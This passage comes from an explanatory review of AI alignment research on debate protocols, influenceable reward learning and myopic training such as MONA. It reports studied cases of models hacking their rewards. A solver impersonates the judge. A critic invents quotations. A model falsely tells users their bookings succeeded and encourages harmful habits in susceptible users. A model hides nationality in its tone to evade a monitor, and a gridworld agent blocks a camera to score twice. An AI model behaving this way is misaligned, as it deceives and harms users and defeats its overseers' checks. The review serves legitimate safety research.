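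Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could trust an argument only if it was short enough to search for a flaw or robust enough to be right unless it contained many flaws.

### Betting on the estimator's mistakes

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) introduces a new protocol in which the prover answers the question and splits its answer into subclaims. The second debater, the estimator, gives a probability for each subclaim instead of having to find the flaw. The prover then picks one subclaim to examine further and bets on whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low.

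Suppose the claim is that at least two of three studies of a drug are sound. All three are sound, and the prover knows this, but the estimator expresses doubt. The parameter ρ, which controls how fast the stakes rise, is 2.

1. The prover answers yes, and the estimator gives the claim a probability of 0.4.
2. A random draw comes out yes with probability 0.4. The prover gets 1/4 if the draw matches its answer, which is worth 0.10 on average.
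3. The prover bets that 0.4 is too low and splits the claim into three subclaims, one for each study.
4. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of answers: 40 per cent that all three studies are sound, 40 per cent that only the first is, and 20 per cent that only the second is. The studies' individual probabilities are therefore 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.
5. These combinations imply a 0.4 chance that at least two studies are sound. The prover gets half the difference between this and the estimator's earlier figure, which is zero because the estimator has been consistent.
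6. The prover picks the third study, where the estimator is furthest from the truth, and bets that 0.4 is too low.
7. The judge examines that study and finds it sound, so the prover gets 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The table compares this estimator with two others.

| Estimator's answers | Initial reward | Consistency reward | Reward from the judge | Prover's total |
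|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain that the claim and all three studies are sound | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Doubts the claim and the studies, as above | 0.10 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Doubts the claim, then accepts all three studies | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.40 |

If a study were too complicated for the judge, the prover would split that subclaim again. The estimator loses least by being honest, because the stakes grow by a factor of ρ each round. When a dishonest estimator finally contradicts itself or the judge checks its estimate, the prover wins back more than it lost in earlier rounds.

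For the earlier example of the number that is not prime, we assume for simplicity that the judge could settle the claim about any one range. The estimator gives "prime" a probability of 0, so the prover gets no initial reward. The estimator then assigns each of the ten ranges an equal chance of being the one that contains a factor, so each claim of "no factor here" has a probability of 0.9. This is consistent with its first answer and doesn't require finding the factor. If the prover bets that 0.9 is too low for some range, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Betting that 0.9 is too high also averages zero. The prover would have earned 0.25 by admitting that the number is not prime.

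### Why the prover leads

An honest prover can commit to its strategy without knowing anything about the estimator. It tells the truth and disputes whichever of the estimator's probabilities is most wrong. The estimator often cannot work out the truth, so it needs to give probabilities that its particular prover cannot exploit.

Suppose the dishonest prover secretly knows which range contains the factor. If the estimator gives every range 0.9, the prover would gain 0.9 by betting that this range's probability is too high. But an estimator that moves second can run a copy of the prover, see which range it would dispute, and lower that probability. An estimator that had to commit first would need a single strategy that works against provers with any private knowledge. The minimax theorem implies that some random mixture of strategies would work, but computing it may be infeasible.

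The proof builds the estimator by replaying a fixed prover many times. The estimator starts by giving equal probability to all 2^q combinations of answers to the q subclaims. As long as some small calculation, which may call the prover, can distinguish these probabilities from the truth by more than δ on average, the proof adjusts them to reduce the difference. A standard result on gradient descent limits the number of adjustments to a multiple of 2^q/δ². The finished estimator contains all the adjustments and calls the prover to apply them.

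Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because choosing each adjustment requires the true answers. The proof shows that a good estimator exists, but training has to find one by other means.

### What the theorem guarantees, and at what cost

The completeness guarantee sets a minimum expected payoff for an honest prover. If the prover knows the answers to its subclaims and its argument is stable (a condition explained below), this minimum is 1/ρ^(d+1) for a debate with d splits, whatever the estimator does. In the drug example, it is 1/4.

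Soundness limits a dishonest prover's payoff. For every prover, there is an estimator that keeps the prover's average payoff to at most the fraction of questions it answers correctly times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error η. In a debate with one split (d = 1) and ρ = 2, a prover that is right 80 per cent of the time gets at most 0.20 + η. At a Stackelberg equilibrium with the prover as leader, the prover therefore answers almost all questions correctly if it has a stable argument that it understands for almost all of them. This guarantee is an average over questions, so any particular answer may still be wrong.

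The estimator's computation, counted in calls to the prover, grows at most in proportion to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The factor q · 2^(3q) is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so each split can produce only a few subclaims. The error η also has to be small compared with the honest prover's reward, which shrinks with every split. With ρ = 2 and ten splits, the reward is 1/2048, and if η is 1 per cent of that, 1/η² is about 42 billion.

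By comparison, an argument that splits each claim into three subclaims for ten levels has 59,049 steps at the bottom, so checking all of them would take far less computation than the bound. For very deep arguments, the bound is lower than the computation needed for a full check only if ρ² is less than q. A trained estimator might need much less computation than the proof's estimator, but this does not follow from the theorem.

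### Stable and unstable arguments

An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε, however the changes are correlated. Suppose all three drug studies are sound, but an estimator gives each a 10 per cent chance of being unsound. If those chances are independent, the chance that fewer than two studies are sound is 2.8 per cent. If studies can only be unsound exactly two at a time, it is 15 per cent. This is the worst case, and it is 1.5 times the doubt about each study, so ρ is 1.5.

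| Argument | Smallest possible ρ |
|---|---|
| At least two of three studies are sound, and all three are | 1.5 |
| Most papers support a claim, and two thirds do | 4 |
| All ten subclaims must be true, and they are | 10 |
| Most of 99 papers support a claim, and 50 do | 50 |

The July 2026 version of the prover–estimator paper corrects an error in the main theorem caused by the definition of stability. The earlier definition used conditional probabilities, which depend on the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition limits the change in each subclaim's probability taken on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and are now coauthors.

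The protocol can reject a true claim if the prover has only unstable arguments for it. Suppose the number in the earlier example is prime, and the prover knows that none of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give "prime" a probability of 0 and each range 0.9. The prover then wins only 0.1 from the judge, less than the 0.25 it would get from an honest estimator, so the estimator gains by lying. Setting ρ to 10 would fix this but would reduce the honest reward to 1/100 with one split and 1/1000 with two.

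The paper regards this as erring on the side of safety, because soundness does not depend on stability. It also argues that people should distrust any conclusion that depends on many imprecise judgements all being right. Such distrust is reasonable for empirical evidence but not for mathematical proofs, in which every step has to hold. The paper suggests that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in a proof checker such as Lean and debate the rest.

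### A protocol in which the order no longer matters

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which shares four authors with the prover–estimator paper, removes the need for a follower that adapts to the leader. In its protocol, the first debater splits its claim into subclaims and states which are true. The second debater can win at once by showing that the argument is too unstable. Otherwise it picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from a linear program, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

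Suppose a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and the first debater says that two thirds do. If the claim is false, at most half the papers support it, so the debater must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those it listed as supporting. A random pick from that list then finds a false subclaim at least a quarter of the time. In general, the chance is at least 1/ρ per level. With five levels and ρ = 4, it is at least one in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates would catch the error 95 per cent of the time. With 99 papers at every level, a full search would have to cover 9.5 billion paths.

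Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, so it no longer matters who commits first. The guarantee also holds for each question separately. Li and colleagues expect such a game to be easier to train than one that relies on a Stackelberg equilibrium. But unstable arguments still lose, and they prove that any protocol that can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving answers needs on the order of ρ^d queries. To do better, a protocol would have to exploit further structure in those judgements.

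### Training a prover and an estimator

The prover–estimator debate theorem describes equilibria, which gradient descent may not reach. Because the game is zero-sum, the prover can ignore the response term if the estimator's reply is exact and unique. But an estimator that lags behind is a weakened follower, and the prover can then earn a high reward from false answers. The paper therefore advises updating the estimator several times per prover update.

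Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, followed this advice in the first experiment to train both players. They used Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on questions about passages several thousand words long, and updated the estimator five times as often as the prover. The smallest estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent. The prover's policy barely changed, and its average reward stayed mostly negative. The larger models did no better.

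Guan and Hou attribute this failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and what gradient descent can learn, and argue that the models' small size is not the main cause. Their evidence is too weak to establish that. In a sample transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the original claim, and the estimator gave almost everything a probability near 0.5. The debates were also shallow, so they hardly tested obfuscation. The estimator learned from a stronger model's verdicts on the subclaims, which is supervision that debate is supposed to make unnecessary. The experiment suggests that small models lack the skills the game requires, but it provides little evidence about what capable models would learn from it.

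### Does the critic need to learn?

Researchers have had more success with a simpler game in which one model proposes a solution, another criticises it, and a weaker model judges. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) was the first to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate, after a 2023 attempt found no significant gain.

A critic can help without being trained. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares debate with a baseline in which the proposer argues for its answer and no critic replies. It measures how well the judge identifies right and wrong answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, using macro-F1, a score that gives both kinds of answer equal weight.

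| Debater | Judge | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 |

The last two changes are not statistically significant. In those pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

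The research group Arcadia Alignment tested whether the critic also needs to adapt. Instead of training the models, it generated many solutions and critiques and kept those that scored best with the judge, which takes less compute. On programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone raised the proposer's win rate but made its solutions less accurate. Adding a critic prevented the loss of accuracy. Choosing the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference, so the critic, as the follower, did not seem to need to adapt. But the main tests covered only 28 questions, and the error margins were too wide to rule out a modest benefit.

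Google DeepMind's results from actual training suggest the opposite. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics, with the smaller Flash Lite as a frozen judge. One network played both the solver and the critic. The table shows the best accuracy each method reached on held-out problems.

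| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after hearing a trained critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45 per cent of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. It also kept accuracy near its peak, whereas accuracy fell when the solver trained against the judge alone. That solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its answers contained them. In preliminary runs, frozen critics did no better than no critic, and Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

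The two groups may disagree because they applied different amounts of optimization pressure. Arcadia Alignment could only select from what its models already wrote, while a solver in training can discover a trick that works on every question and that a frozen critic never learns to expose. Kenton and colleagues' comparison is also confounded, because they used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate for debate and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Some of debate's apparent stability could therefore come from slower training, and running the baseline at the lower rate would help to test this.

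Training the critic can also make the judge worse. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this. When Kenton and colleagues used a weaker judge, the critic invented quotations and made false accusations, which the judge often believed. Letting the solver reply in a further round made the weaker judge more reliable.

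The judge may also limit what an honest critic can achieve. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues trained critics with access to the correct answers. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions correctly learned reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly. The theory of prover–estimator debate avoids this difficulty by assuming that the judge answers the final question correctly. The UK government's AI Security Institute lists systematic human error as a major open problem for debate, and asks whether an estimator could block questions that exploit people's biases.

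## Reward learning that the policy can influence

An evaluator that keeps learning can pick up new mistakes from the policy it evaluates. If the policy's training accounts for how the evaluator will change, the policy has an incentive to steer that change. Restoring the response term creates this incentive, so developers may sometimes do better to leave the term out. In the one-bit prover–verifier game, for example, training worked only without it.

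### Flattering the rater

Suppose that answers in the length example can also flatter the person who rates them, by an amount m between 0 and 1. Flattery lowers an answer's true utility by 2m, but it makes the rater overestimate that utility by 3m:

true utility = 4L − L² − 2m

rater's label = 4L − L² + m

The reward model still scores an answer as φL, so it cannot represent flattery. Retraining on the policy's current answers sets φ to 4 − L + m/L.

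With φ held fixed, an alternating policy's score does not depend on m, so flattery does not raise it. If the policy starts without flattery, it settles at L = 3.2 with a utility of 2.56, as before.

A policy that anticipates retraining takes into account that flattery raises φ by m/L and therefore its own score by m. It sets m = 1 and L = 1.78. The better length raises its utility by 1.39 and the flattery lowers it by 2, so its utility is 1.95 instead of the 3.95 that a policy with foresight achieved when flattery was impossible. If full flattery had lowered utility by less than 1.39, the policy with foresight would still have done better than the alternating one.

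### Riggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyse agents that learn a reward function while acting to maximise it. They describe a learning process by the probability P(R | h) that it gives to each reward function R after a complete history h of actions and observations. Let R_h be the average of these reward functions, weighted by their probabilities. The agent then chooses a policy to maximise

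E[R_h(h)], where the policy generates h.

The history appears twice because the agent's actions affect both what happens and which reward function scores it. A policy with foresight faces the same kind of objective in the length example, where the length it chooses also determines φ.

A learning process is **uninfluenceable** if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment. Formally, there must be fixed probabilities P(R | μ) for each possible environment μ such that

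P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) P(μ | h), summing over environments.

The agent's history then only provides evidence about which environment it is in. A process is **riggable** if the agent's policy can change the expected value of R_h, and unriggable otherwise. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but an unriggable process can still be influenceable.

In the paper's main example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and adopts the answer as its reward function. Banking is easier, so the child can get a reward of 10 under the banker's reward function but only 1 under the doctor's.

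| What the parents would say | Learning process |
|---|---|
| The same career, with banker and doctor equally likely | Uninfluenceable |
| Banker or doctor with equal chances, independently | Unriggable but influenceable |
| Mother says banker, father says doctor | Riggable |

In the riggable case, the child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask. Suppose that asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1 point under either reward function. The child still asks her, even though this is the worse action under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 it would get after asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable process never gives up reward in this way.

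An agent can also gain by avoiding learning. In a small gridworld version of the example, the agent gives each career a probability of 1/2 until it asks a parent. When both parents would say doctor, it avoids them and goes straight for the banker's money. It expects a reward of 4.9, but gets −0.1 under the doctor's reward function.

The proposed remedy is to use the reward function the agent would have learned by following some default policy, such as walking straight to the mother. The agent's real actions then cannot change which reward function is used. In the gridworld, an agent trained this way goes for the doctor's stethoscope and gets 0.9. But developers would have to define the learning process rigorously in advance, and Armstrong and colleagues concede that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

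Foresight can help even when the process is riggable. The original length example has accurate labels but is still riggable, because φ = 4 − L depends on the length the policy chooses. Foresight helps there because retraining scores the policy's actual answer at its true utility, whereas in the flattery example that answer gets the rater's inflated label.

### How an outer loop can restore foresight

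Developers can give a policy foresight without writing down a response term. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies algorithms whose behaviour changes the data they later receive. An incentive to cause such a change is present if the change would improve performance. The incentive is hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and revealed if the learner would act on it given enough capacity and training.

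They built simple tests for hidden incentives. In one, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 0.5 but lowers the next reward by 1, so an agent that always cooperates averages 0 and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues trained the agent on immediate reward alone, so they wanted it to defect. Cooperation would show that an action's effect on the agent's future situation had influenced training.

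Agents trained by an ordinary policy-gradient method almost always defected. The researchers then added an outer loop, population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate. Each agent still learned only from immediate reward, but when the population was large and the intervals were short, the agents often came to cooperate. Results were similar in a prediction task where predicting one number wrongly made another number easier to predict at the next step.

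The outer loop can restore foresight because it compares agents after their data have changed in response to them. The same could happen in RLHF. Suppose a developer trains several alternating policies in the flattery example, each with its own reward model, and copies the policies that score highest after retraining. A policy with no flattery scores 2.56. One that happens to have m = 0.5 settles at a length of 3.32 and scores 2.76, although its true utility is only 1.26. Selection therefore favours flattery, even though no policy's own gradient increases it.

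This failure can occur without an outer loop. Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, came to cooperate most of the time in 10 of 30 runs while optimising only immediate reward. An agent that usually repeats its last action tends to cooperate just after it has cooperated, when rewards are higher, so it overestimates the value of cooperating. These runs began from a specially chosen state and a planted memory of defecting. Without that preparation the agent always defected, so the runs don't show how common the failure would be.

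Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the agents through separate copies of the environment. If one agent cooperates, the next agent to enter that copy benefits, so the outer loop is less likely to select the first agent for cooperating. Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20 per cent with ten agents and the shortest interval.

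In a simulated news service with ten types of user and ten types of article, context swapping did not noticeably reduce the drift in users' interests or in the mix of users. Showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. In 20 trials with 20 recommenders each, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner but also sped up the drift. Above about 60 per cent accuracy, it caused more drift than ordinary training did at the same accuracy. Krueger and colleagues suggest that context swapping did not help because the copies of the service had diverged, so a recommender suited to one was not suited to the next. Reward models trained on different policies could diverge in the same way.

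### Manipulation by short-sighted policies

Leaving out the response term removes a policy's incentive to change its evaluator, but the policy can still exploit weaknesses the evaluator already has. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In each round, the model talked to these users, and training made highly rated answers more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

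The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings. When a booking tool failed and users could not see the error, it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would reward this. It did so even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible. It identified them from cues in their descriptions and treated everyone else appropriately. The largest model tested, with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

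The training did not account for how users might change between rounds. The therapy and political conversations had only one turn, so the model did not need to plan ahead within a conversation either. Extending the horizon to up to ten steps did not clearly increase the harm, but training was unstable at that length, so this is only weak evidence that longer horizons are safe.

Two remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety data, up to 75 per cent of the training set, barely reduced the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. It also improved the model's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, which could give developers false confidence. Removing conversations that another language model judged harmful worked better in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out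 of booking instead. The users were language models, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the users' feedback was unrealistic. The results therefore show what training does when feedback has these flaws, but not how many real users give such feedback.

A longer horizon can create or remove an incentive to influence people. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give an example of each. In one, a system can expose a man to conspiracy theories. He values the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. The total becomes positive at the third step, so a system with a long enough horizon will influence him. They prove this more generally for cases with two possible sets of preferences. If the changed preferences allow a higher long-run average reward than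 the original ones, influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough.

Clickbait has the opposite pattern. It attracts clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system that looks only one step ahead chooses it and a system with a longer horizon avoids it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

Keeping a person's initial preferences as the fixed standard does not always work. If the man in the example already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, the system will keep him that way even if he later changes his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find that each one either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious allows influence only if the person would prefer the result to having no system, whichever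 preferences he could come to have. In the conspiracy example, no action meets this condition.

### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

If developers simply shorten a policy's horizon, it may fail at tasks that need planning. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose having an overseer supply the foresight. MONA stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. At each step, the agent chooses an action a in state s to maximise

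r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the action leads to. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead credits an action with all the later reward that follows from it, including any reward the agent gets because the action made later evaluation easier to pass.

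In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them, so its first step influenced how its second was evaluated. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that bad code could easily pass. With MONA and the same rewards at each step, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The result held across ten random seeds for each method.

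In a second experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to omit the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. In the data, nationality perfectly predicted the right decision, although the model was not supposed to use it. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of the rewritten text, and a monitor did not detect this. Changing only the stated nationality sharply reduced this model's accuracy but had little effect on the model trained with MONA.

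Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but not later states or rewards. It can therefore still gain by flattering the overseer who approves its current action. They say that MONA does not prevent sycophancy or other single-step exploits.

The overseer's approval also has to be independent of real outcomes. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that a frozen model made from the summary, the agent again learned to encode nationality. The frozen model did not learn, but its decisions still depended on the summary, so the approval score rewarded the agent for influencing them.

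MONA's main drawback is lower performance. A MONA agent will almost by definition earn less measured reward than an ordinary one and is unlikely to discover good plans that its overseer cannot recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol, which experts at first took for a mistake. In 2025 they advised against using MONA for the systems of the time and recommended improving monitoring first, because they intended it for much more capable systems.

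*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested whether a learned overseer could provide the approval. In the Camera Dropbox gridworld, the agent should push one box into a hole, but it can block a camera and push in two. The table combines data from the original MONA release and Heath's best run.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
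| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The exploit did not reappear with the learned overseer, but the agent rarely completed the task. Heath trained it for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the failure to too little optimisation. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to discover the exploit, so the exploit's absence is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

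### Changing the labels or choosing what gets labelled

Supporters of the response term can reply that foresight corrects errors when labels are accurate. In Gauthier and colleagues' experiments, the policy could influence which answers got labelled but not the labels themselves. Supporters can also point out that short-sighted policies exploit evaluators too, as they did with the simulated users.

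The flattery example supports both parts of this reply. Suppose the reward model can also score flattery, with the formula φL + ψm, and the policy's answers vary slightly in how much they flatter. With inflated labels, retraining gives ψ = 1, because the label rises by 1 for each unit of flattery. An alternating policy then flatters as much as it can while staying at L = 3.2, and its utility falls to 0.56. The table gives the true utility in each case for a policy that starts with almost no flattery.

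| Labels | Reward model can score | Without foresight | With foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflated by flattery | Length | 2.56 | 1.95 |
| Inflated by flattery | Length and flattery | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| Accurate | Length | 2.56 | 3.95 |
| Accurate | Length and flattery | 2.56 | 3.95 |

The effect of foresight depends mainly on whether the policy can influence the labels or only which answers get labelled. If it can influence only which answers get labelled, foresight leads it to give answers that correct the reward model's errors. If it can also influence the labels, foresight gives it a reason to do so by flattering the labellers, but this makes matters worse only if the policy would not have flattered them without foresight.

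A large reward model can probably recognise ordinary flattery, so the second row may describe current language models better than the first. That weakens the case for leaving out the response term. But restoring the term would also reward the policy for influence that the reward model cannot recognise, including kinds that developers have not thought of. Before restoring it, developers therefore need evidence that their labels are hard to manipulate.

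There is some evidence that human labels are easy to influence. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports a choice-blindness study in which people compared texts and the experimenter secretly swapped some of their choices. Participants failed to notice 91 per cent of the swaps. This suggests that people often have no firm preference, although an experimenter who swaps answers has more power than a policy that can only write persuasively.

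Wu also corrupted the labels used to train reward models with between 86 million and 2 billion parameters. The reward signal halved only when between a sixth and a third of the labels were corrupted, so a small share of bad labels does limited damage on average. But the usual accuracy measure barely changed, so developers relying on it could miss the problem. With half the labels corrupted, choosing the highest-scoring of several answers worked no better than choosing at random, even as the reward model's scores kept rising. An average can also hide harm to a minority, as it did when only 2 per cent of the simulated users were susceptible.

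Some of the problem remains even when the labels are honest. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) shows that RLHF can amplify a policy's biases when the biased answers are also higher in quality, because a comparison records which answer people prefer but not why.
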